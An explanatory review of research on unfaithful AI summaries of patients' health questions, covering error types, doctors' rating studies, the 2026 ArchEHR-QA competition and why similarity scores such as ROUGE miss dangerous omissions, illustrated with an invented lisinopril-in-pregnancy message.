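# Unfaithful AI summaries of patients' health questions, and human review as a safeguard

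## What a question summary is and when it is faithful

A consumer health question is a question about health that a member of the public writes in their own words. These questions tend to be long because people include their history, their worries and what a relative said, with the thing they want to know somewhere in the middle. A question summary is a short question, often 15 words or fewer, that should keep the information needed to answer the original. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write these summaries, and the results usually read well. But the summary can still be a different question from the one the patient asked, and whoever answers it may have no way to tell.

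### Why anyone shortens a patient's question

According to *Semantic annotation of consumer health questions*, many people find it hard to reduce a health problem to a few search terms, and some research suggests that their short queries return poor results. So they turn to forums and question sites, where they can describe the problem in full. Software that processes these long questions then has to do the condensing that patients found hard.

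Some summaries are used in search systems, which match the question against a library of trusted answers. Every stray detail gives the system something else to match. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019), of the US National Library of Medicine, reported in *On the Summarization of Consumer Health Questions* that peripheral information leads to substantially more false positives, meaning retrieved answers that do not fit. In a companion paper, *On the Role of Question Summarization and Information Source Restriction*, they examined the effect of conciseness and concluded that summarisation plays a key role in getting better answers.

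A summary can also guide a model that writes its own answer. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, matched 134 forum posts to anonymised hospital records. With a licensed clinician, they rewrote each post as the question a clinician would take it to be, which cut the average length from about 91 words to about 10. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a 2026 research competition on this data in which software did the rewriting, with a limit of 15 words.

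Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, won the rewriting part of that competition with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their program cuts off anything past the fifteenth word and uses the short question to pick out sentences from the hospital record. It then gives the model that writes the reply the short question, the chosen sentences and the full clinical note. The patient's own message is not in that bundle. (Soni and Demner-Fushman gave their models both versions of the question, which looks like the safer design.)

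Searching with a short question instead of the patient's narrative gave Hosen and colleagues more relevant results but missed more of the relevant sentences. The share of retrieved sentences that were relevant rose from 50.6% to 61.4%, while the share of relevant sentences that the search found fell from 74.4% to 64.5%. The winning system also left out details when it shortened questions. One patient described a dull to deep pain and listed trihexyphenidyl, thorazine and cocaine, but the system's version asked only about possible causes of persistent chest pain. The team wrote that a human clinician would have flagged the drug history immediately. They also warn that a poor rewrite can degrade the search and then the answer.

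The third destination for a question summary is a clinician's inbox. Jain, Jangra and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Medical Document Summarization*, name doctors as the main audience for summaries of patients' questions. The demand comes from patient messaging. Nearly 90% of US health systems now have a patient portal, a website or app where patients can message their care team. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that messages rose 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the volume has stayed high. However, much more has been published about question summaries for search systems and answering models than about their use in clinicians' inboxes in practice.

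### MeQSum and the rule of the minimum

Much of the research uses one dataset, MeQSum. To build it, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman took 1,000 questions that people had sent to the National Library of Medicine, and three medical experts wrote a summary of each. Each summary had to be as short as possible while still allowing someone to retrieve correct and complete answers to the original question. A medical doctor then checked all 1,000 summaries, marked each as perfect, acceptable or incorrect, and replaced the incorrect ones. Human-written summaries that researchers use as the standard for scoring a model's summaries are called reference summaries.

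Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, report that the MeQSum originals average 83 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads) and the summaries 14. Zhang, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *Focus-Driven Contrastive Learning for Medical Question Summarization*, report lower averages for the same dataset, 60.8 and 10.1, most likely because they counted words. By either count, the experts removed more than four-fifths of the text. The originals vary widely in length, with a standard deviation of 67 tokens.

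One MeQSum patient is recovering from a massive stroke that paralysed the left side of the body. The patient keeps coming across a product called neuroaid, believes that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved it, and asks whether any approved treatment helps. The experts summarised this as "What are treatments for stroke paralysis, including neuroaid?" The summary seems fair, since it keeps the condition and the product while leaving out personal details. It also leaves out approval, but a decent answer would probably cover that anyway.

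Another reference summary is harder to defend. A patient with pseudogout, a form of arthritis, asked which other problems might make the condition worse, how to treat those problems, and whether calcium supplements were a bad idea. The reference summary is "what are the treatments for pseudogout?", which gives someone answering it no particular reason to mention calcium.

How much counts as the minimum depends on who will answer the question, and the rule does not settle this. For *A Dataset and Benchmark for Consumer Healthcare Question Summarization*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 questions from Yahoo Answers, averaging 177 words, and told their experts to keep the minimum and key information. One writer asks about manic depression and says, in both the title and the text, that they sometimes think of ending it all. The experts' reference summary asks for the symptoms,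 causes and treatments of manic depression. That works as a query to a medical encyclopaedia, but a message to a doctor should not leave out the suicidal thoughts, which were the most urgent thing the patient wrote. A small language model, DeepSeek 7B, kept them in its summary, and a scoring method that counts words shared with the reference would mark it down for doing so. Expert references are a useful standard for the search task their writers had in mind, but a weaker standard of safety.

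### Faithful summaries and the ways to fail

A summary is faithful when it is consistent with what the patient wrote. The terms for failures usually come from research on news. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished between machine-written summaries that misuse material from the article and those that add material the article never contained. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the distinction to medical text in *FaMeSumm*. An intrinsic error is a statement that contradicts the original, and an extrinsic error is one that the original does not support. Paraphrases and statements that a reader could directly infer from the patient's words are neither kind of error.

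*FaMeSumm* also divides the errors into finer types. Intrinsic errors include a wrong entity (such as a drug or number), a wrong relationship between two entities, and a "not" that the model drops or inserts. Extrinsic errors include extra facts and stock phrases that a model has picked up from its training examples. The paper also counts loss of detail as an extrinsic error. In its example, a parent asks what to give an 8-month-old for constant vomiting, and the model writes "What are the treatments for vomiting?" This classification is odd, because the summary leaves out the baby but adds nothing.

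It is clearer to treat omission as a separate kind of failure. Every summary leaves things out, so an omission counts as a failure only when the missing detail changes what a correct answer would be. *CARE* (2026), which deals with summaries of hospital stays, makes a similar distinction. Under its grading scheme, a summary gets partial credit if it is incomplete but does not distort the clinical meaning, and fails if it changes the meaning by omitting a turning point in the patient's course.

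Some evaluations count omissions as errors and others do not, which matters when comparing their error rates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for an automatic checker of clinical notes that its authors had in production use. The original instructions were not to flag missing information. The revised instructions were to flag any missing finding, diagnosis, medication, allergy or warning sign that was material to the patient's care. A note that left out a penicillin allergy could pass under the original instructions but should fail under the revised ones.

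The question focus is the condition, drug or problem that the patient is asking about. Some questions have two, as when a patient asks how a drug affects a disease. Basu and colleagues distinguish the focus from the question type, which is what the patient wants to know about the focus, such as its cause, its treatment or how likely a child is to inherit it. Getting the focus wrong usually ruins the summary. In an example from Zhang, Dou and colleagues, an older model, BART, summarized a parent's message about a son with gender dysphoria as "What are the treatments for weight loss?" A model can also lose the focus by leaving words out, as when one of the early MeQSum systems reduced a question about third-stage kidney failure to one about treatments for "failure".

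### A constructed example

The following message is invented, and so are the summaries of it.

> I'm nine weeks pregnant and I've taken lisinopril for high blood pressure since last year. For about a month I've had a dry cough that keeps me awake, and my sister says it's the tablets. I don't have any swelling in my lips or face and I can breathe fine. I don't want to waste anyone's time but should I stop taking it?

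A faithful summary would be "Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of a cough while pregnant?" Hypertension is high blood pressure, so the change of word doesn't alter the meaning.

The sister is right that lisinopril often causes a dry cough, but the pregnancy matters far more. The drug's US label has a boxed warning that it can injure or kill a developing fetus, and that prescribers should stop it as soon as possible once they learn of a pregnancy. High blood pressure in pregnancy is also dangerous. The right answer is therefore to call the prescriber or maternity team the same day, so that they can switch her to a safer drug.

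Here are four bad summaries of the same message, with the answer that each would deserve.

| Summary | Error | Right answer to that summary |
|---|---|---|
| Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of a cough? | Omission: the pregnancy is missing | The cough is a common side effect and rarely dangerous. Keep taking the tablets and ask at the next appointment about a switch, perhaps to losartan. |
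| Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of cough and swollen lips while pregnant? | Intrinsic: "no swelling" has become swelling | Take no more and get emergency care now. This may be angioedema, a reaction that can close the airway. |
| Should I take lisinopril for a cough while pregnant with hypertension? | Intrinsic: the drug's side effect has become the reason for taking it | No. Lisinopril does not treat coughs, and pregnant patients should not start it. |
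| Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension and heart failure because of a cough while pregnant? | Extrinsic: the patient never mentioned heart failure | Get urgent medical assessment. With heart failure, a cough can mean fluid in the lungs. |

Whoever answers has made no mistake in any of these rows. Each answer suits the question as it arrived.

The first row is probably the worst because its calm, ordinary advice keeps a pregnant woman on a drug that can harm the fetus, and the suggested replacement carries the same boxed warning. The second leads to a frightening and unnecessary trip to hospital, but the opposite error, reporting real swelling as none, would hide an emergency. The third answer happens to be broadly right about lisinopril in pregnancy, but it is written as if she were not yet taking the drug, so it doesn't cover replacing it. The heart failure added in the fourth is easy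 to believe because doctors prescribe lisinopril for it.

The faithful summary also leaves out the sister, the sleepless nights, the exact week of pregnancy, and the absence of swelling. A clinician might want the absence of swelling kept, since it rules something out. Dropping it does not count as an omission here because it would not change the main advice, but two careful reviewers could disagree.

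### Faithful is not the same as true

Suppose the same patient had added that losartan is safe in pregnancy and asked whether she could swap. She would be wrong about losartan, but "Can I swap lisinopril for losartan, since losartan is safe in pregnancy?" would still be a faithful summary, because it reports what she believes and wants to know.

A model could rewrite this as "Which blood pressure drugs are safe in pregnancy?" That is a better medical question, but a correct answer might list safe drugs without mentioning losartan. She would still hold her false belief, and she may act on it if she has losartan at home. The person answering can correct a false belief only if the summary includes it. Including it does carry a risk, because a search system given a false premise may return pages that go along with it. That risk should be addressed in how the question is answered. *Decide less,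 communicate more* (2025), on checking medical claims, proposes that a system ask patients questions to bring out their incorrect assumptions, then address them with empathy.

Maynez and colleagues were more accepting of additions in news summaries. They noted that researchers had reached no consensus, and argued that outside knowledge is acceptable if it is true and improves the summary. Over 90% of the unsupported additions they found were wrong, which gives some reason for caution, but they were studying 2020 systems summarising BBC articles, so the rate is weak evidence about current models. A more lasting objection is that a model can use general medical knowledge to infer what patients on lisinopril usually have, but not to establish what this patient has.

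### Four points at which a person could catch the error

The patient could check the summary before it is sent. She knows that she is pregnant and that nobody has told her she has heart failure, so she could correct all four bad summaries, although to correct the omission she would have to notice that her pregnancy is missing. Vanderbilt Health, a health system in Tennessee, has run a similar check since April 2026. An assistant in its portal asks a few follow-up questions and drafts a message, which the patient can edit or discard in favour of the original wording. The draft is more detailed than what the patient first typed, so an added or altered fact is a more likely error than a missing one.

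A clinician reading the summary could notice the error, but how much they can notice depends on what else is on the screen. A summary that presents lisinopril as a cough remedy should look wrong to any doctor. If the summary leaves out a pregnancy, nothing in it shows the omission, and at nine weeks the pregnancy may not be in the medical record either. Some products avoid the problem by keeping the patient's full text. Accurx's *How AI helps your GP understand your request* describes a request form for general practices in Britain's National Health Service in which a model asks the patient up to five extra questions and practice staff then read the full request.

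The clinician could also catch an error in the summary later, while editing a draft reply, which a model writes for the clinician to edit, send or discard. WashU, the university in St. Louis, and its partner health system BJC use such a tool from Epic, a medical records company. Their clinicians receive more than 5 million portal messages a year. The tool reads the patient's message and parts of the record and drafts a response, which a member of the care team always reviews. Because the tool works from the message itself, experience with it is only indirect evidence about question summaries. If a draft is based on a bad summary, the clinician sees fluent advice and has to go back to the original message to find the error.

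Last, the patient could catch the error when reading the advice, and sometimes no one else has the chance. In August 2026, Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* announced an assistant that immediately answers patients' questions about their records inside the portal. Many more people ask general chatbots. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* cites OpenAI's count that about a quarter of ChatGPT's regular users, then 800 million, asked a health question each week. The pregnant patient would surely notice advice about swollen lips that she does not have. But advice that her cough is harmless and that a switch to losartan can wait would look like a direct reply to her question, and she would see the problem only if she already knew that lisinopril and losartan are dangerous in pregnancy.

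## Expert ratings of summaries: which errors occur and how often

No good figure seems to exist for how often current models get question summaries wrong, so it is unclear how many errors there are for a patient or clinician to catch. In the studies where doctors rated summaries, the models date from 2023 or earlier, the researchers asked the doctors different things, and the doctors often disagreed. The ratings still show which errors happen and how hard it is for doctors to agree on what counts as an error.

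### An early count of error types

For the 2023 paper *FaMeSumm*, Zhang and colleagues had models of the time summarise 100 random texts from each of three collections: health questions in English, radiology reports in English, and online conversations between patients and doctors in Chinese. They checked the summaries by hand and found errors in 47% of them.

| What the model did | Kind of error | Share |
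|---|---|---|
| Wrote a stock phrase learned from its training examples | Extrinsic | 18.00% |
| Added a fact that the source does not contain | Extrinsic | 14.50% |
| Linked two things or actions wrongly | Intrinsic | 5.25% |
| Dropped or inserted a "not" | Intrinsic | 3.50% |
| Named the wrong thing or number | Intrinsic | 3.00% |
| Lost a detail needed to describe the situation | Omission (extrinsic in the paper) | 2.00% |
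| Turned a question into a statement, or the reverse | Intrinsic | 0.75% |

Additions make up 32.5 of the 47 points, contradictions 12.5 and omissions 2.

The 47% pools three quite different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues give no separate figure for questions, so it can't be quoted as the error rate for question summaries. Their examples suggest that the mix of errors differs a lot between tasks. All four examples of contradictions come from the Chinese conversations. One summary gave a 176 cm patient's height as 1717 cm, and another dropped the "not" from a doctor's statement that a lung disease cannot be detected in its latent period. The researchers also noticed that errors with "not" were more common in the Chinese data than elsewhere.

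Their example of a stock phrase comes from radiology. The model reported no sign of acute heart or lung disease, a sentence that appeared many times in its training data, although the radiologist had seen what might be a little fluid around the lung. Patients' questions contain fewer set sentences than radiology reports do, but their summaries also have a stock phrase, "What are the treatments for ...?" Models wrongly produced it for the boy with gender dysphoria and the patient with kidney failure, and the human-written reference used it for the patient who asked about calcium and pseudogout. A model trained on such summaries could easily learn to produce a question about treatments by default.

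Only the omission example comes from the health questions. The summary reduced an 8-month-old's constant vomiting to "vomiting". Babies that age can dehydrate quickly, and several common anti-sickness drugs for adults are unsuitable for them. A good answer to the summary could therefore harm this child, so it is odd that omissions rank so low in the table.

I suspect the 2% is too low. The shares add up to exactly 47%, so each faulty summary seems to have received a single label, and one that both added a fact and lost a detail would count only once. The researchers also defined a faithful summary as one free of contradictions and unsupported statements, which gives a checker little reason to go looking for what is missing. (The arithmetic has another oddity. Shares that move in quarter points cannot be counts out of 300. They would fit 400 summaries, perhaps because two models summarised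 one of the collections.)

### Three doctors and 100 questions

The same paper has a second set of ratings that covers only questions. Three doctors judged summaries of 100 consumer health questions without knowing which system had written each one. The systems included GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and PEGASUS, a Google model built for summarising. FaMeSumm is PEGASUS with extra training that contrasts faithful summaries with unfaithful ones.

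Zhang and colleagues counted the votes in two ways. Under the majority rule, a summary was faithful if at least two of the three doctors judged it faithful. By that count, 60 of GPT-3's summaries were faithful, 71 of PEGASUS's and 76 of FaMeSumm's. Under the unanimous rule, which required all three doctors to agree, the numbers fell to 37, 54 and 66.

The researchers also reported Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement among several raters exceeds chance. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For GPT-3's summaries, two doctors picked at random would have given the same verdict 74% of the time. The doctors called about 58% of these summaries faithful, and two people voting "faithful" at random at that rate would agree 51% of the time. The doctors' agreement was therefore 23 points above chance out of a possible 49, which gives a kappa of 0.47.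 Across the systems, kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.65, which researchers conventionally call moderate to substantial agreement.

The full distribution of votes can be calculated from the two vote counts and the kappa, because only one split of the remaining votes reproduces each published kappa. The table shows the results, including those for CLIFF, a rival training method.

| System | All three doctors: faithful | Two of three | One of three | None | Kappa |
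|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37 | 23 | 16 | 24 | 0.47 |
| PEGASUS | 54 | 17 | 18 | 11 | 0.43 |
| PEGASUS with CLIFF | 59 | 11 | 11 | 19 | 0.65 |
| FaMeSumm | 66 | 10 | 17 | 7 | 0.47 |

Of FaMeSumm's 100 summaries, 7 were rejected by all three doctors, 24 by a majority, and 34 by at least one. Its error rate therefore ranges from 7% to 34%, depending on how many doctors must object. The choice of rule can also change which system looks better. All three doctors accepted 59 of CLIFF's summaries and 54 of plain PEGASUS's, but a majority accepted 70 of CLIFF's and 71 of PEGASUS's.

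These votes probably overstate how well doctors agree when they work alone, because the researchers counted them after the three doctors had rated the summaries and discussed their major disagreements. Each doctor could still keep their own view.

All three doctors also judged every summary from every system to be coherent, including the 24 GPT-3 summaries that no doctor thought faithful. Someone who sees only the summary therefore can't rely on clumsy writing as a sign that it is unfaithful.

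The doctors found that GPT-3 made more extrinsic errors than the other systems. One patient described red, raised sores with "bulbs of liquid" on the back, shoulder and arms, and asked about treatment. GPT-3 summarized this as a question about treatments for a skin infection caused by staphylococcus bacteria. The patient had not mentioned an infection, so the summary added a diagnosis. Blisters have many causes, and antibiotics would not help with some of them.

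The other systems, including FaMeSumm, produced questions about the treatments for "raised bulbs of liquid", and Zhang and colleagues marked no error in them. These summaries contain nothing false, but they omit the location of the sores, which clinicians rely on heavily to identify a rash. If the doctors applied the same standard, their ratings also miss some omissions.

Another patient had tested positive for covid-19 and asked how long to quarantine, how long they would be contagious and when they could safely go back to work. CLIFF summarized this as a question about the incubation period (the time between catching the virus and falling ill), which is no use to someone who has already tested positive. Another system summarized it as a question about treatments. FaMeSumm kept the question about returning to work, which seems the best single question to keep, though a patient who lives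 with an elderly parent might have cared more about being contagious.

GPT-3 was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it learned the task from 10 examples, while the other systems had 1,000. It is also a very old model, so its 40% failure rate is weak evidence about its successors. The doctors did not rate the human-written reference summaries, so it is unknown how many of those they would have rejected.

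### One doctor's 82%

A later study, *Faithful Summarization of Consumer Health Queries*, has a higher figure. Abrar, Oeshy and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on English and Bangla questions. Their method picks out the sentences that contain medical terms, and then the model writes the summary. For the English questions, a medical doctor judged whether the summary kept all the critical information and whether it was consistent with the original. The doctor answered yes to both for 82% of the summaries.

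The test is a good one because it counts omissions as failures. But the 82% is not comparable with FaMeSumm's 76%, because the doctors and the questions they were asked were different. The study also used only one doctor, so it has no measure of agreement. Judging by the votes in the table above, a second doctor could have produced a noticeably different number.

Abrar and colleagues do not state how many summaries the doctor read. If it was 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 88%, and if it was 50, from 69% to 90%. These ranges do not account for the possibility that the doctor was unusually strict or lenient.

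The following year, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) set more demanding requirements in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist. These include at least two independent experts for each review, a justified sample size, an agreement statistic and an account of how the experts settled their differences. Most research in the area would struggle to meet these requirements. Of the 216 studies the team reviewed, 98% did not refer to any reporting standard, and the team judged 89% to be at high risk of bias.

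### No doctors' ratings for 2026 models

Software, rather than doctors, scored the newest systems. In the question-rewriting part of the 2026 competition, which Hosen and colleagues won, entrants had to shorten patients' messages to 15 words. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), by another team that took part, describes the scoring. Software compared each entry with a question written by a clinician, across 167 cases, 147 of them for the final test. It used four measures of similarity, covering wording, meaning and medical concepts, and the average of the four decided the ranking.

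Hosen and colleagues came first with 31.2 out of 100, just ahead of teams with 30.8 and 29.9. The score measures how similar a summary is to the clinician's, not the percentage of summaries that were faithful. A faithful summary that uses different words from the clinician's, or picks a different part of a long message, gets a low score. The team cites its lead on one of the measures as proof that it shortened the questions without losing their meaning, but a similarity score can't prove that, and the team's own example of the lost drug history is evidence against it.

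An experiment in the same paper gives a sense of how much these scores depend on style. When Hosen and colleagues showed the model three worked examples, its score for matching wording rose from 18.8 to 32.6 on the same practice questions, and its score for matching medical concepts rose from 9.2 to 17.2. Some of the gain may well come from better summarising, but some surely comes from imitating the clinicians' phrasing.

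I suspect the 2026 models contradict patients and invent facts less often than PEGASUS did. Omissions may not have fallen as much, because a 15-word limit forces any writer to leave out most of a long message.

### GPT-4 against the experts

In the best-known study in this area, Van Veen and colleagues tested eight models on several kinds of medical text, then blindly compared summaries from the best model, GPT-4, with summaries by medical experts. For patients' questions, the experts' summaries were the MeQSum references. GPT-4's prompt included examples of other questions with their expert summaries, and an instruction to write one question of 15 words or less.

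Of the ten physicians, five were hospital doctors in internal medicine, who read the patients' questions and progress notes (the daily notes doctors write on hospital patients). The other five were radiologists, who read the radiology reports. For each task, the five physicians saw the same 100 texts, each with two unlabeled summaries side by side in random order. They rated on a five-point scale which summary captured the important information more completely, which contained less false information, and which contained less unimportant information.

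Across the three tasks, the physicians rated the two summaries as equivalent in 45% of cases, preferred GPT-4's in 36% and preferred the expert's in 19%. A "case" is one physician's answer to one of the three questions, so the 19% is not the share of texts on which the expert wrote the better summary. These percentages are also not error rates, because physicians could rate two summaries as equivalent when both left out a pregnancy, or prefer a bad summary to a worse one.

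GPT-4's lead was smaller for patients' questions alone. The scale runs from −10 (a strong preference for the expert) to 10 (a strong preference for the model).

| Physician | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All five | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agreement | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

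The result on completeness seems fairly reliable. All five physicians tended to favour GPT-4, and length does not explain this, since its summaries averaged 15 tokens and the experts' averaged 14. But at least an eighth of the ratings must have favoured the expert, because the scores could not otherwise have a standard deviation of 6.5 around an average of 1.6.

The result on correctness is much weaker, although it was statistically significant in the team's test. If the points on the scale are evenly spaced, one step is worth 5, so the average of 0.6 is about an eighth of a step. Most of that comes from the third physician. Without that physician's ratings, the averages for correctness and conciseness would both drop to about 0.2. The fourth physician saw no difference in correctness between the two summaries in any of the 100 pairs.

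The last row of the table is the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the physicians' scores rose and fell together, with 1 as perfect agreement. For correctness, it was 0.31 on patients' questions but 0.74 when the same five physicians read progress notes. Both figures are for the average of the five physicians' scores. The standard conversion to a single reader lowers the 0.31 to about 0.08, so you could predict almost nothing about which summary one physician would find more correct from another's opinion. This is partly because many pairs were ties, which leaves little for the scores to agree on. Still, a clinician has to make this judgement when checking a summary for false statements.

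### Diabetes and neuropathy

One of the questions in the study mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy". GPT-4 repeated the phrase as it stood, and the expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy".

Neuropathy is nerve damage, often felt as numbness or burning in the feet. The patient listed diabetes and neuropathy separately, but the expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", which means that diabetes caused the nerve damage. The guess was sensible because diabetes is a common cause, but people with diabetes also get neuropathy from other things, including alcohol, chemotherapy and a shortage of vitamin B12, which long-term use of the diabetes drug metformin can cause. Someone answering the expert's version would probably write about controlling blood sugar and might never suggest a B12 test.

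GPT-4's version is more faithful by the definition used here. It is consistent with what the patient wrote whether or not the patient meant that the diabetes had caused the neuropathy, while the expert's version contains an extrinsic error unless the patient meant that. A search system might still do better with the expert's version, because "diabetic neuropathy" is the name of a condition with its own pages. In a second example, a patient asked about tests and where to get them. GPT-4 rephrased the question, while the expert broadened it to tests and treatments.

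*Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, described this as a tendency to be literal that could be an advantage or a limitation, and the physicians only sometimes preferred it. This may partly explain why they disagreed about correctness, since a strict reader will count the expert's "diabetic neuropathy" as false information, while a reader who thinks the expert understood the patient will not.

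### Fabrications and possible harm

In the final version of the study, which also counts fabricated information, Van Veen and colleagues found that GPT-4 misread something ambiguous in 6% of samples, changed a fact in 2% and invented information in 5%. The experts' figures were higher, at 9%, 4% and 12%.

These figures are the closest the study comes to error rates, but they are not specific to patients' questions, and the 12% for experts may overstate their errors. Radiologists and hospital doctors wrote many of the expert summaries while treating the patient, so they could have known things that were not in the text the model received. Some radiology summaries, for instance, compare the scan with an earlier one. The team told the physicians to disregard such phrases, but other knowledge gained from treating the patient would be harder to recognise. This problem doesn't arise with patients'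 questions, because the experts who wrote the MeQSum summaries had only the message.

In one case, a summary of a progress note included a urinary tract infection that was not in the note. The physician reading it assumed the model had made the mistake, but the expert had made it. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that reviewers have expectations about who makes which errors.

The team then took pairs in which one summary was more complete or more correct, and asked physicians what harm could result if a clinic used the worse one. The physicians estimated that the expert summaries would have a higher likelihood of possible harm than the AI summaries (14% versus 12%) and a greater extent of possible harm (22% versus 16%).

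These results don't measure the harm from question summaries, because the 71 pairs came from radiology reports (27) and progress notes (44). The method also counts only the difference between the AI's summary and the expert's. Where the two were about equally good, the team assumed no harm, even though both could have left out the same important fact, such as a pregnancy, and put the patient at risk.

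### Criticism of the reader study

Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) open *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, with Van Veen and colleagues' claim that models can outperform medical experts. They write that a careful analysis of the study's experimental design and evaluation calls this claim into question. They do not critique the study point by point, so their reasons have to be inferred from their criticisms of the field.

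Several of those criticisms hardly apply to the study by Van Veen and colleagues. Of the 20 studies in the review that used human raters, it was one of only 4 that reported how well the raters agreed. It was also the only one of the 30 studies to analyse risks to patients, and one of the few to hide from raters who had written each summary. Some of the weaknesses in its results are visible only because the team published each physician's scores.

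Other criticisms do apply to the study by Van Veen and colleagues. It used 100 documents for each task, but Bednarczyk and colleagues cite advice that an evaluation of a tool for clinical decisions should cover at least 130. They also want tests on data from other sources. MeQSum has been public since 2019, so GPT-4 may have been trained on its questions and expert summaries. Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out for a proprietary model.

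The most important criticism for patients' questions is that researchers often fail to define what a summary is for. The physicians had to decide which summary better captured the important information, without a particular user in mind. What is important differs between a search engine and a doctor, as with the message about manic depression and suicidal thoughts. Two physicians who imagined different users could disagree about the same pair of summaries and both be right. Van Veen and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that different specialists would want different summaries of the same patient.

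The study's results support a narrower claim than the one in its title. Given good examples to copy, a 2023 model wrote question summaries that five doctors found somewhat more complete than the MeQSum references and about as correct. I find that believable, and it's a reason not to assume that the human-written version is the safe one. The study doesn't establish that either version was good enough to act on.

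### How references and raters limit an error rate

Most published scores for question summaries measure similarity to a human reference, so mistakes in the references distort the scores. A model can score lower for keeping the calcium that the pseudogout reference left out, or for not writing "diabetic neuropathy".

It is hard to say how many references are wrong. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of models that look up medical literature before they answer, lists 96.9% agreement between annotators for MeQSum, far higher than the agreement between doctors in the studies above. The figure probably reflects the checking stage, when a doctor looked over finished summaries. Most people will accept a reasonable summary even if they would have written a different one or haven't compared it line by line with the message.

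Zhang and colleagues trusted the references less because they had noticed faithfulness problems in their own training data. They used software to find references with medical terms that the patient's message did not contain, and treated those as bad examples. This filter is crude, since it can reject a correct paraphrase such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure". Even so, FaMeSumm did slightly worse without it. Under the majority rule, doctors judged 73 of 100 summaries faithful instead of 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

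Doctors can judge summaries directly, without a reference summary, but the result depends on which doctors are asked, how many, and what they count as an error. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite rates of invented or unsupported content in medical summaries from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and the method of evaluation. This range is too wide for a clinic to predict how its own system will perform.

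Disagreement also limits how well human review can work. Zhang and colleagues recommend that at least one medical practitioner check every FaMeSumm summary before it reaches a patient. The doctors' votes in their study suggest how well such a check might work. A majority of the three doctors rejected 24 of the system's summaries, and together the three cast 55 of a possible 72 votes to reject those summaries. If the majority was right, the average doctor caught 76% of the bad summaries. For the other systems in the table, the figure was between 79% and 88%.

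Those numbers probably overstate how well a reviewer would do in practice. Each doctor's own vote counted toward the majority, the three had discussed their disagreements, and the study was designed to find unfaithful summaries. A clinician with a full inbox has none of those advantages, but might be more careful with a real patient than with a test question.

Doctors may also find it harder to agree on the summaries that a better system still gets wrong. All three doctors rejected 24 summaries from GPT-3, 11 from PEGASUS and 7 from FaMeSumm, while the number that exactly two rejected stayed about the same, at 16, 18 and 17. CLIFF does not fit this pattern, and 100 questions is a small sample. But it would make sense for training to remove the obvious errors first and leave the ones that a single reviewer is most likely to miss.

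Researchers must decide which outputs are erroneous before they can calculate a catch rate, the share of those outputs that reviewers correct or reject. They know which are erroneous if they planted the errors themselves, but if a single doctor labelled the errors, some of the reviewers' apparent misses and catches will only reflect differences of opinion.

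## Benchmark tests of detecting and reducing errors

Doctors are expensive raters and disagree with each other, so most research on question summaries uses software to score the summaries. None of the common scores is a reliable measure of whether a particular summary is safe to answer, and they are worst at detecting omissions. Researchers also use the same scores to train models and to choose between summaries, which makes many of the reported improvements hard to interpret.

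### Scores that need a reference summary

ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Each gives precision (P), the share of the summary's words that match, and recall (R), the share of the reference's words that match. They are usually combined into F1, which equals 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both P and R are high.

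The faithful summary of the constructed message from the pregnant patient on lisinopril is "Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of a cough while pregnant?" If this 12-word summary is the reference, all 10 words of the summary that leaves out the pregnancy match it, so precision is 10/10, recall is 10/12 and F1 is 0.91.

MEDCON applies the same arithmetic to medical concepts. Software looks up both texts' terms in the Unified Medical Language System, a US government database that gives different names for the same thing a single code, so "hypertension" matches "high blood pressure". The table shows hand-calculated scores for the four bad summaries and for a faithful one that uses different words.

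| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of a cough? (pregnancy missing) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension and heart failure because of a cough while pregnant? (heart failure added) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Should I stop lisinopril for hypertension because of cough and swollen lips while pregnant? (swelling invented) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
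| Should I take lisinopril for a cough while pregnant with hypertension? (side effect turned into reason) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Is my dry cough in pregnancy a reason to quit my blood pressure drug, lisinopril? (faithful) | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

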